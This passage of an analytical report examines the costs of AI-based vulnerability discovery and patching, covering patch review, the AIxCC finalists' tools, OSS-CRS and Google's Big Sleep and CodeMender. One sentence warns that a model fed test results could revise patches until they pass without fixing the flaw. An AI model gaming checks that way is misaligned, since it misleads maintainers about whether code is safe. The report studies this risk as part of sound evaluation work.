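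The two person-weeks of reviewing, about $8,000 at $100 an hour, cost 23 times as much as the combined model fees. The reviewers had 110 cases to check, 53 from one agent and 57 from the other, so each case took about 44 minutes and cost about $72.70. If three runs at one flaw count as a single attempt, Claude Code's cost per correct patch is

*($1.90 + $72.70 × 53/63) ÷ (33/63) ≈ $120.*

The same calculation gives $141 for MultiRetrieval. At $50 an hour, the figures would be $62 and $74. Review would cost less than the model fees only at a wage below $4.27 an hour.

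Cheaper models would probably do little to lower the cost of a correct patch. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been free, Claude Code's cost per correct patch would have dropped only from $120 to $117, whereas it would have dropped to $75 if all 53 of its plausible patches had been correct. An automatic check that caught half of the 20 wrong patches would have saved about $730 of reviewing, six times what Claude Code spent on the model.

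The estimate of 44 minutes could be too high or too low. Two people checked each patch, and some flaws probably had several patches to check, one from each run. A maintainer who knows the code might also need less time. But the reviewers only had to decide whether a patch was correct, while a maintainer also has to fit it into the project and release it.

Even $141 is less than the $600 to $4,000 an engineer would cost at the same wage, based on Semiconductor Engineering's figure of 6 to 40 hours to fix a vulnerability. But the agents repaired the easier flaws. Together they fixed 36 of the 63, and Zhang and colleagues describe those 36 as textbook cases where the crash report directly shows the cause. Typical fixes added a missing boundary check or chose a safer setting for an XML parser. In at least three cases, the organisers had planted a backdoor labelled with the word "flag", and the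 agent only had to delete it. A human engineer would also have fixed many of the 36 quickly.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Zhang and colleagues sort the rejected patches into five kinds:

- Some suppressed the symptom and left the cause in place. For flaws that made the PDF library PDFBox loop forever, agents added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and didn't correct the loop itself.
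- Some fixed only part of the flaw. In another PDFBox case, an agent made the XML parser safer against malicious files but left out a critical security setting.
- Some changed what the program does. In libavif, an image library, a patch gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels.
- Some introduced a new bug. In systemd, which manages services on Linux, the program released the same piece of memory twice. A patch removed one of the calls that release memory, and the program then leaked memory.
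- Some showed a lack of specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, patches confused the length that a network packet claims to have with the length that the program had verified. An attacker can forge the claimed length.

Functional tests missed these errors because they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A project with more thorough tests should therefore pay less for review, and the results in *Vul4Py* support this. Each of its 100 Python flaws comes with an exploit test, which checks whether the flaw is gone, and the project's ordinary tests, which check whether everything else still works. Across the systems it compared, 119 patches passed the exploit test. Of these, 15 failed the ordinary tests, and manual inspection found 98 of the remaining 104 equivalent to the developers' fixes.

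Only 6% of the plausible patches in *Vul4Py* were wrong, compared with roughly 40% of the plausible cases in the competition test. The gap probably has more than one cause. *Vul4Py* includes only flaws whose developers added or changed a test when they fixed them, and such projects are likely to have better tests than most. The competition flaws were also in different languages, C and Java. At $72.70 per review, the systems in *Vul4Py* would together have needed about $77 of reviewing for each correct patch, compared with $117 for Claude Code in the competition test.

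Skipping the functional tests would save only the price of machine time and would let through patches that break existing functions. In *PATCHEVAL*, which covers 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, 13 combinations of models and agents produced 638 patches that stopped the exploit, but only 557 of these also passed the functional tests. The tests thus rejected 13% of the patches, the same share as in *Vul4Py*. The scoring did not include a manual review of the remaining patches, so *PATCHEVAL*'s success rates are rates of plausible patches.

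### The finalists' patch accuracy

In the competition final, the share of a team's patches that the organisers scored as accurate ranged from 23.3% to 100%:

| Team | Patches counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |

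Across all seven teams, 99 of the 202 counted patches (49%) were accurate. Zhang and colleagues take the figures as a sign that most finalists made fewer semantic errors than Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. The comparison is weak because accuracy in the final measured something different. The organisers relied on tests, so a patch with a subtle mistake could count as accurate. They also treated surplus patches as errors, so a good patch could count as inaccurate. Patches that failed the functional tests counted neither for nor against a team.

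The rule on surplus patches may explain much of the low accuracy of Theori and Fuzzing Brain. Their errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Duplicate patches are a nuisance for a maintainer, but they are a different problem from a patch that breaks the program.

Shellphish's filters probably contributed to its perfect score. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, looking for inputs that still crashed it, and had a language model judge whether the patch was superficial. Five minutes of machine time costs much less than 44 minutes of a reviewer's time. However, fuzzing catches only patches that still let the program crash, and would not detect wrong colours in an image. Strict filters can also discard good patches. Shellphish and Trail of Bits each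 proved 28 flaws, but Shellphish had only 11 scoring patches while Trail of Bits had 19. Zhang and colleagues also report a configuration problem in Shellphish's system, so the filters may not be the main reason for the difference.

### Repair prices in four tests

Four tests give both a success rate and an average model fee per flaw:

| Flaws | Repair system | Model | Repaired | Fee per flaw attempted | Fee per repair |
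|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 in C and Java | Claude Code, three runs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | $1.90 | $3.62 |
| 63 in C and Java | MultiRetrieval, three runs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | $3.52 | $7.15 |
| 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | Direct prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | 41 | $0.002 | $0.01 |
| 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | Direct prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | $0.023 | $0.10 |
| 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | $1.13 | $4.90 |
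| 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | $2.93 | $13.77 |
| 80 in C and C++ | SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | $1.29 | $3.82 |
| 80 in C and C++ | SWE-agent | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 30 | $0.11 | $0.29 |
| 80 in C and C++ | VulnResolver | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60 | $0.07 | $0.10 |
| 55 in C and C++ | KeaRepair | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | $0.30 | $0.36 |

The repairs in the first two rows passed manual review. The repairs for the sets of 230 and 80 flaws passed only automatic checks, so their fees are per plausible patch.

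The 230 flaws are those in *PATCHEVAL*. In a direct prompt, the model received the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw and an example of how developers had fixed a similar one. It had to answer in a single response, without running anything. SWE-agent and OpenHands are coding agents that can also search the project and run commands in it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their repair system on 80 flaws from a collection called SEC-bench. For each flaw, the system received a written bug report, the code and a working proof of concept. It wrote five patches, discarded those that didn't stop the proof of concept and chose the most common of the rest. Choosing the most common patch without discarding any first would have cost the same in model fees but repaired only 50 flaws. On the full collection of 200 flaws, the system repaired 135 at about 11 cents each.

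KeaRepair, the system in *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair*, looks up how developers fixed flaws with similar causes before it writes a patch. It took under 50 seconds per flaw.

The table leaves out *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, which deals with flaws in software built on language models, because it reports cost per passing repair rather than per flaw attempted.

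In these results, the price of a repair depends more on the model and method than on whether the code is C or Python. On the 80 C and C++ flaws, SWE-agent cost 13 times as much per repair with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which also repaired three more flaws. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fees per plausible patch were similar in two independent tests, at $3.82 for SWE-agent on the 80 flaws and $2.26 for Claude Code on the competition flaws.

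### An agent at fifty times the price

*PATCHEVAL* ran Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without an agent, which allows a direct comparison of cost and repairs. Prompted directly, the model repaired 52 of the 230 flaws at 2.3 cents per flaw attempted. With SWE-agent, it repaired 53 at $1.13 per attempt, about 49 times as much. The whole set cost about $5 with the direct prompt and $259 with SWE-agent, so the one additional repair cost about $254. OpenHands, another agent, cost more than twice as much as SWE-agent and repaired fewer flaws than the direct prompt.

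However, SWE-agent repaired nine flaws that neither the direct prompt nor OpenHands did. A team could try the direct prompt on all 230 flaws, then run SWE-agent only on the 178 that still failed the tests. If both repeated their results, this would cost about $206 and repair at least 61 flaws. The additional repairs would cost at most about $22 each, much less than $254.

The cost of review also weakens the case against the agent. At $72.70 per review, a plausible patch costs $72.80 with the direct prompt and $77.60 with SWE-agent, a difference of about 7%. The agent would match the direct prompt's cost per correct patch if its plausible patches were correct slightly more often, for example 64% of the time compared with 60% for the direct prompt. *PATCHEVAL* relied on tests to judge the patches, so it is unknown whether the agent's were correct more often.

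The gap between agents and direct prompts was much wider in *Vul4Py*. OpenHands repaired 41 flaws and a direct prompt repaired four, even though both used Claude Sonnet 4 and the prompt listed the exact lines the developers had changed. The other two agents repaired between 22 and 41. APPATCH, a specialised repair tool that used the same model but doesn't run the code, repaired two.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. *PATCHEVAL* asked for a new version of a function and removed unrelated edits from the developers' fixes, after which about 45% of the fixes were ten lines or fewer. *Vul4Py* gave the model whole files and required a patch in a strict format, and the median fix in its collection changed 65 lines. An agent can correct a patch that doesn't apply or run, but a model prompted directly gets only one attempt.

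In *Vul4Py*, an agent repaired about ten times as many flaws as a direct prompt. Counting only model fees, the agent would therefore cost less per correct patch only if each attempt cost less than about ten times as much. If each attempt cost 49 times as much, the ratio in *PATCHEVAL*, the direct prompt would cost less per correct patch. But it would leave 96 of the 100 flaws unrepaired, so it would be a poor choice for someone who needs most of them fixed.

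### Locations, feedback and the size of the fix

The price of a repair depends heavily on what the system knows at the start. *PATCHEVAL* also ran three agents without telling them which function was vulnerable, so they had to find it from a description of the flaw. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Agent | Repaired with location | Fee per repair | Repaired without location | Fee per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
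| SWE-agent | 53 | $4.90 | 32 | $17.16 |
| OpenHands | 49 | $13.77 | 43 | $24.82 |
| Claude Code | 43 | $4.56 | 29 | $50.77 |

A repair was between 1.8 and 11 times as expensive when the agents weren't given the flaw's location, because they used more tokens and succeeded less often. Claude Code's figures may be unrepresentative, since Anthropic designed it for its own models. When *PATCHEVAL* paired it with DeepSeek-R1, Claude Code repaired only six flaws, and nearly all its failures were due to a 30-minute time limit.

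Giving a model the wrong location for a flaw can be worse than giving it no location. Three models repaired an average of 46 flaws when they received only the vulnerable function. They repaired 54 when the exact lines that needed to change were also marked, and 43 when the marked line was more than five lines away. A search tool that reports flaws imprecisely may therefore raise the cost of repairing them.

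Giving the models test results made an even bigger difference. When *PATCHEVAL* showed the models why their patches had failed and let them try again up to five times, the direct prompt with Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 52 repairs to 122, overtaking the more expensive SWE-agent, which went from 53 to 105. If each retry cost as much as the first attempt, six prompts per flaw would come to about 26 cents per repair. The true figure could be higher because each round adds text to the prompt, or lower because the system can stop once a patch passes.

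After ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro had repaired 134 flaws. Without feedback, all 13 combinations of models and agents had together repaired only 98. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off. Their system repaired 49 flaws with one candidate patch, 60 with five and hardly any more with ten, so it is worth paying for only a few retries.

Feedback also carries a risk, because the same tests that told the models what was wrong decided whether a patch counted as a repair. A model could revise a patch until it passes the tests without removing the flaw, so some of the 122 repairs may be worth less than the original 52. If feedback increases the share of wrong patches among the plausible ones, the added cost of review offsets part of the saving in model fees.

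Average prices also don't show the difference between small and large fixes. In *PATCHEVAL*, without feedback, the systems repaired 32.5% of flaws whose official fix was one to five lines long and 7.7% of those that needed more than 20 lines. At the same fee per attempt, a plausible patch for a flaw in the second group would cost about four times as much. None of the systems repaired any of the seven flaws whose fix touched more than two files, so the test provides no price for these.

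### Prices on newer models

Most of these results are out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp are all 2025 models, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Success rates such as the 23% in *PATCHEVAL* are therefore weak evidence of what current systems can repair.

KeaRepair repaired 46 of 55 flaws (84%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only 2026 model in the price comparison. SWE-agent repaired 23% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two results don't show that repairs have become cheaper and more reliable, because the flaws, programming languages and repair systems were all different. VulnResolver repaired 75% of its flaws with a 2025 model and at a lower price than KeaRepair, which suggests that the method and the choice of flaws account for much of the difference between KeaRepair and SWE-agent.

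Measuring a price trend would require running the same repair system on the same flaws with an older and a newer model. The closest comparison is from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who ran SWE-agent on the 80 C and C++ flaws and changed only the model. The fee per repair was $3.82 with one model and $0.29 with the other. Both models date from 2025 and come from different companies, so the difference mainly reflects the gap between an expensive vendor and a cheap one. None of the four tests compares a 2025 result with a 2026 result in this way, so they don't establish how fast the price of a repair is falling.

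Another problem with a rerun on older flaws is that a newer model may have learned more of the official fixes for published vulnerabilities from the public code in its training data. *PATCHEVAL* acknowledges that earlier exposure to fixes could have inflated its results. The competition's hand-written flaws avoided this problem at the time, but any model trained after those flaws and their fixes become public could learn them too.

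## The competition systems on live open-source projects

All seven finalists published their code, and several have since run their systems on live open-source projects. They spent roughly $20 to $90 per reported flaw there, compared with $940 or more per proven flaw in the final. But the lower figures cover little besides model fees, and most of that money went to finding flaws rather than repairing them. Maintainers have fixed dozens of the flaws, but the teams don't report how many of the fixes were patches their systems wrote.

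### From a cloud cluster to one machine

Outsiders could download the systems after the final but mostly couldn't run them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven codebases and found that they depended on a competition cloud that no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own services for tracking model fees, rebuilding patched programs and testing them. These services were so tightly coupled to the rest of each system that nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another team's patching agent.

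Three teams later released standalone versions, and Shellphish published a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) describes a version of the company's system that runs on a typical laptop, with a model budget suited to a single project. Chin and colleagues report that a run without budget limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

OSS-CRS is a common framework for running these systems on one machine. Its developers include Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim. In one configuration file, the user lists the systems to run and sets each one's processor cores, memory and language-model budget in dollars. The framework then builds the systems' own tools, compiles the target project, and starts the search. Every request to a language model passes through a proxy, which adds up the fees and blocks further requests once a system has spent its budget.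 The systems share their results as files, so one can write a patch for a crash that another found. To test a patch, the framework restores a saved copy of the compiled project and rebuilds only what changed, which saves machine time on large projects.

The competition systems also had trouble with ordinary build systems because they assumed particular tool versions and file locations, which often did not match those of other projects. OSS-CRS instead uses the build instructions that more than 1,000 projects already maintain for OSS-Fuzz.

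Chin and colleagues needed about eight person-days to move the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis to the framework, and one more to add a patching agent based on Claude Code. At $100 an hour, this work would cost about $7,200. They left out a component that works out mathematically which input would reach a given piece of code. It had caused compatibility problems and contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition. According to a later abstract for the security conference WOOT '26, the framework now includes components from every finalist.

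The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, accepted OSS-CRS in April 2026. It also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system. OpenSSF's Cyber Reasoning Systems Special Interest Group develops the tools and sets out good practice for using them. Diecks (2026) writes in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the foundation will also provide people to help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

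### Writing the missing harnesses

Unlike the competition's scored challenges, a real project may have no harness, or its harnesses may not reach the vulnerable code. simdutf, a text-conversion library used in the JavaScript runtimes Node.js and Bun, already had a harness, but it always provided a large enough output buffer. FuzzingBrain wrote a new harness that called the "safe" version of a library function with a very small buffer. Within 12 minutes, FuzzingBrain had confirmed that the function wrote its output before checking whether there was room. The maintainers fixed the flaw within a week.

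*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes QuartetFuzz, the FuzzingBrain group's tool for writing fuzz harnesses automatically. It divides a project into groups of related functions, ranks them by danger and writes harnesses for the top five. Model fees were about $300 for 115 groups, plus $500 to generate better starting inputs for four projects. Of 81 crashes that the researchers sorted, 44 were false alarms caused by mistakes in the harnesses. Removing these before reporting kept the error rate low. The researchers sent 42 reports, including five for Java and JavaScript projects, and 40 described real bugs.

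### The 27 flaws from the final

Ada Logics included machine-written patches with several of the reports it sent maintainers on the 27 real flaws. Woeste doesn't say how many of these patches the maintainers accepted or what Ada Logics' checking cost. If the checking took one working day per flaw at $100 an hour, it would have cost about $21,600, more than any finalist except Team Atlanta spent on model fees in the final.

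Some of the effort was probably unnecessary. Woeste thinks some projects fixed bugs before the reports arrived because the teams had already sent them the harnesses, which found the same bugs. She suggests that the systems should check a project's documentation to see which bugs it treats as security problems. This filter would be cheap because a few model requests would replace some of an engineer's time.

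### Flaws found and fixed since the contest

The later campaigns differ in how much they report about maintainers' responses and spending:

| Campaign | Projects | Flaws reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Published spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 26 | 62 | 43 | 36 | None given |
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 19 | 41 | 26 | 23 | Budget of about $200 per project |
| QuartetFuzz | At least 23 | 42 | 29 | 20 | About $800 in model fees |
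| Atlantis on OSS-CRS, first test | 8 | 10 | 4 | 3 | Limit of $50 in model fees per campaign |
| Atlantis on OSS-CRS, later count | 16 | 25 | 17 | 9 | None given |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Not given | 22 | Not given | Not given | None given |

"Confirmed" includes the fixed flaws. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some flaws twice. For example, the same six flaws in the printing system CUPS appear in both FuzzingBrain's own list of 62 and the tests of its rebuilt version, FuzzingBrain V2. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 flaws in 12 projects, all fixed, in its abstract, but 41 flaws in 19 projects in its detailed results.

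42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other software, according to Woeste. Theori has turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, and has used it to find flaws in the databases Redis, Postgres and MariaDB, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The article doesn't give the number of flaws Xint found or its cost.

Maintainers had fixed 58% of the 62 flaws FuzzingBrain found by February 2026. The team reported only two or three flaws per project on average, with a working proof for each and often a proposed patch, so its reports probably put little strain on any one project. The response still varied a lot between projects. The CUPS maintainers fixed all six of their flaws, while all five in BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, were still pending.

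None of these counts shows how many machine-written patches maintainers accepted. FuzzingBrain V2 can't write patches, and its developers list patching as future work. A language model wrote the patches in the first OSS-CRS test, but researchers reviewed each one by hand before sending it. Three of the ten flaws had been fixed by the time the paper was written, but the paper doesn't say whether the maintainers used the proposed patches.

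### Prices per flaw in real projects

A budget of $200 for each of 19 projects would put FuzzingBrain V2's total at about $3,800, or $93 per reported flaw and $165 per fixed flaw. These figures are rough because the group adjusted the budget to the number of fuzzers in each project and doesn't report what it spent. Every project in its results had at least one flaw, so if the group left out projects where it found nothing, the true cost per flaw was higher.

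QuartetFuzz cost about $20 in model fees per real flaw and $40 per fixed flaw, not counting machine time and the work of sorting crashes. The study's sponsor reviewed the bugs from the four projects that had agreed to collaborate and paid a $120,000 bounty for them, 150 times the model fees for the whole study.

The first OSS-CRS test used half of a 32-core machine for up to 24 hours per project. Assuming one campaign per project, which the paper implies but doesn't state, the model fees for all eight projects were at most $400. A later OpenSSF benchmark of the framework used 245,330 processor-hours for about $10,000, or 4 cents an hour. At that rate, eight days on 16 cores would cost about $125. The total is then at most about $525, or roughly $53 per flaw, $175 per fixed flaw and $66 per project. Atlantis spent an average of about $1,900 per challenge in the final.

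Staff time could easily exceed all of these costs. At $100 an hour, one hour of checking would more than double the cost of each flaw that FuzzingBrain V2 found. Patches also need review. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, although they had all passed every automatic check. The patches probably came from the test in Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), which ran ten combinations of agents and models on 63 crashes from the final. At the earlier estimate of $72.70 per review, those error rates mean that reviewing costs $91 to $121 per correct patch. Finding a flaw cost about that much or less in all three campaigns.

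By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, and DARPA had awarded them $830,000 of the $1.4 million available in bonuses, Cybersecurity Dive reports. That is $10,000 per flaw. DARPA also tracked how the teams worked with maintainers, so the bonuses covered more than finding flaws. However, they were prizes, and the teams' actual costs may have been much lower.

### Failed searches in FuzzingBrain's benchmark

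Sheng and colleagues also tested FuzzingBrain V2 on the 40 planted C flaws from the final. It found 36 for $1,785.60, or about $50 each. In the final, the original system spent $75,400 and proved 28 flaws, or about $2,700 each. But the new version had a much easier task. The researchers told it which harness and error-detection tool would reveal each flaw, so it didn't have to search the other combinations. Its cost also appears to include only model fees.

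More than half of the money went on searches for the four flaws the system missed. Successful searches cost an average of $19.40 when the system knew which code had changed and $35.20 when it scanned a whole project. Two failed full scans, of systemd and of the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, each used more than $320 after the last flaw they found. Stopping every search at $50 would have saved most of this money, but it would also have missed several flaws that cost more than $100 to find.

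### Whether the open tools are cheaper

Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists' tools are "far cheaper" than the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars in model fees. Trent Brunson, a research director at Trail of Bits, told the publication that companies scanning with Claude might "spend $50,000, $75,000 on tokens and not even realize it" and find only unimportant bugs. The article describes the finalists' tools as similarly effective but doesn't cite a test that compares them with the commercial products.

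Brunson's figure is what a company might spend on a large codebase without a limit, while the prices of $20 to $90 are per flaw and come from small campaigns with strict budgets. Anthropic's OpenBSD campaign cost some hundreds of dollars per finding, which is more than the open tools' prices, but the gap is much smaller than Brunson's figure suggests. A company could also set a $200 limit on a scan with Claude.

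The open tools' code is free, but most of them still depend on commercial models from the large laboratories, which users have to pay for. FuzzingBrain V2 ran on three Claude models in its benchmark, and the first OSS-CRS test used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On the competition's flaws, a laboratory's own coding agent did well at a similar price. OpenSSF ran five agents through OSS-CRS, with three trials each, on a subset of 51 planted flaws:

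| Agent | Model | Flaws found | Model fees per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | $10.91 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.1 | 43 | $2.11 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | $1.77 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | $1.26 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | $1.09 |

If each flaw had its own three trials, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 cost about $36 per flaw found, compared with about $50 for FuzzingBrain V2 on its 40 flaws. This counts against the claim that specialised open tools are far cheaper, but it doesn't show that Claude Code is cheaper, because the sets of flaws and the rules differed. The choice of model made a bigger difference. GLM-5.1, which anyone can download and run, cost about $8 per flaw found. Opus found four more flaws than GLM-5.1, at an extra cost of about $340 each.

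Sheng and colleagues report a result more favourable to the specialised tools. In their test, FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 flaws and Claude Code with the older Opus 4.5 found 26, even though a person could guide Claude Code for up to two hours per challenge. Sheng and colleagues built FuzzingBrain V2 and chose the test, and they don't give Claude Code's costs.

It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of tool find equally difficult flaws in real projects. FuzzingBrain rated 22 of its 62 flaws high or critical, but these are its own ratings. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested Claude models on 77 challenges based on published bugs, some of which the group's own tools had found. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 60 of them with little more than the source code, a harness and a command line. In 13, none of the three models tested caused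 a crash. A frontier model can therefore find bugs in most of this code without a specialised system, though it was given a working harness, and any crash counted, not only the original bug. The opposite test would run the open tools, with the same budget, on code where Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws.

The organizations making the claim also have an interest in it. Theori sells Xint, and DARPA paid for the competition. Trail of Bits doesn't sell its system, but its reputation could benefit from it. The company also works with OpenAI. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a joint project in which dozens of Trail of Bits engineers use models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to find and fix flaws in open-source software. In the first week, they opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. The engineers' salaries may well have cost more than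 the models.

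## Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google's Big Sleep, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the security team Project Zero, searches code for flaws. CodeMender, which DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes fixes, and open-source projects had accepted 72 of them by then. Google doesn't give the cost of a finding or a fix in its announcements of the two systems or in its documentation and price list for CodeMender. These sources do show which stages need staff, and CodeMender's customers can now measure part of the cost.

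### How Big Sleep found its first flaw

Big Sleep found its first flaw in real software in SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and programs, including browsers. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent a change with its description and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. This method, called variant analysis, gives the model a specific theory to start from: there was a bug here, so there is probably a similar one nearby. Attackers already do this by hand because it is cost-effective.

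The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, could read the code and run SQLite in a debugger. It first tried a test that came with the change, but the test needed a module missing from its copy of SQLite. It then looked for built-in features that would reach the same code and wrote a one-line query that crashed the program.

The crash was in a different function from the one the agent set out to examine. SQLite uses column number −1 to mean a table's row number. The function that crashed turned column numbers into positions in a short array without allowing for −1, so it calculated position −2. In a normal build, SQLite would then have written to memory outside the array, which an attacker could probably have exploited. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

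Project Zero then fuzzed the same program for 150 processor-hours and didn't find the flaw. That is about $6 of machine time at the 4 cents an hour of OpenSSF's later benchmark. The agent may have cost more, but Project Zero doesn't say how many changes it examined, how many runs failed or how many tokens it used, so neither the campaign cost nor the successful-run cost is known. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent, though that was a judgement about 2024 models.

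### The flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) calls it critical and "known only to threat actors". Walker believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. Google did not identify the attackers (The Hacker News, 2025), so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

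MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, credits a Google analyst, Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". It rates the severity as high, at 7.2 out of 10, one level below critical. Joyce (2025) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, had learned that someone was about to exploit the flaw. Without Big Sleep, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand to find it.

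The model fees for this search may have been small, because Google knew roughly where to look from the intelligence. A full cost per finding would include the analyst's time and a share of the intelligence work, which few other defenders could afford. Vendors also had to add the fix to products that contain SQLite. MITRE's entry lists two Siemens products, RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW and SIDIS Prime, that were vulnerable until they were updated.

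### How CodeMender writes and checks a fix

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses Google's Gemini Deep Think models, a debugger and a code browser to find the cause of a flaw before changing anything. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a buffer, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines. In another case, the agent had to modify the project's own system for generating C code.

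CodeMender then checks each patch in several ways:

- Static analysis examines the code without running it, and solvers test whether particular conditions can ever occur.
- Fuzzing and the project's tests run the changed program to look for new failures.
- Differential testing compares the behaviour of the old and new versions.
- A second language model compares the two versions of the code and looks for unintended changes. If it finds one, the agent revises the patch.

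Human researchers reviewed every patch that passed these checks before Google sent it to a project. The second model is meant to catch unintended changes in behaviour, which were one of the reasons reviewers rejected roughly 40% of the plausible cases in the competition test. If it catches many of them, it should save more in reviewing than it costs in tokens. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the researchers rejected, so the size of the saving is unknown.

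### The published counts

Google's first public list of Big Sleep findings contained 20 flaws in open-source software, according to Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI*. Experts had validated the reports, but Google was still withholding technical details until patches were in place. The list doesn't give the number of fixes released. Google keeps a public tracker of the flaws it has disclosed.

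CodeMender's 72 fixes date from the six months before its announcement, and some went to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This count is stricter than those in most benchmarks because maintainers had accepted the patches. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches Google submitted in total, how many of the 72 were for flaws that Big Sleep had found, or how many had shipped in a release.

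CodeMender has since become a commercial product that searches for flaws as well as repairing them. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) announced in July 2026 that customers could use it to scan their code, verify flaws by building and running exploits, and generate patches, which a developer must approve. The announcement quotes satisfied customers but doesn't update the count of 72 open-source fixes or give a success rate. Customers' fixes may be in private code, so even an updated count could miss much of what CodeMender now does.

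A search tool from Mandiant, Google's security company, shows how much checking a fast search can require. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the tool found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen code. Over ten months, it scanned tens of millions of lines and produced tens of thousands of findings. Twelve of these have received public CVE numbers, and about a dozen more are in disclosure. Flaws in a client's private code don't normally get public numbers, so the share of findings with a CVE number isn't a success rate.

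Mandiant's agents debate each suspected flaw and discard the weak ones, but a consultant still reproduces every finding the agents confirm. Assuming one hour per finding, reproducing 100 findings would take about six people two working days. Automatic filtering reduces this work only if it removes false findings before they reach a consultant.

### What an estimate would need

The accounts of Big Sleep and CodeMender make it possible to list the expenses, though not to add them up:

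| Stage | Machine costs | Staff work | Figures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Little | Selecting code changes, gathering intelligence | Hours per search |
| Search and proof | Model fees, running the program | Little | Tokens and machine time for all runs, including failures |
| Triage | Little | Validating each report | Reports checked, share rejected, hours |
| Writing and checking a patch | Model fees, builds, tests, fuzzing | Little | Tokens and machine time per attempt, attempts per plausible patch |
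| Review | Little | Google's researchers read each patch | Patches reviewed, share rejected, hours |
| Acceptance and release | Project's automatic tests | Maintainers review and ship the patch | Patches submitted, share accepted, hours |

The number of runs and the reviewers' hours would help most in estimating the cost. Google Cloud still lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at the equivalent of about $1.25 per million input tokens, so anyone could work out the approximate model fees for Project Zero's SQLite experiment if Project Zero published the token total. For CodeMender, reviewing time probably matters more, since it was the largest expense in the one repair test that recorded it. Google credits 13 contributors in the CodeMender announcement, but the list doesn't show how many hours they worked or how much of that time went into building the system.

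Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, says that discovering a flaw now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*. The patching figure is elapsed time, which is hard to convert into a cost because a patch can wait for weeks without anyone working on it. Viernickel also sells a product meant to shorten that delay.

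### What customers can measure

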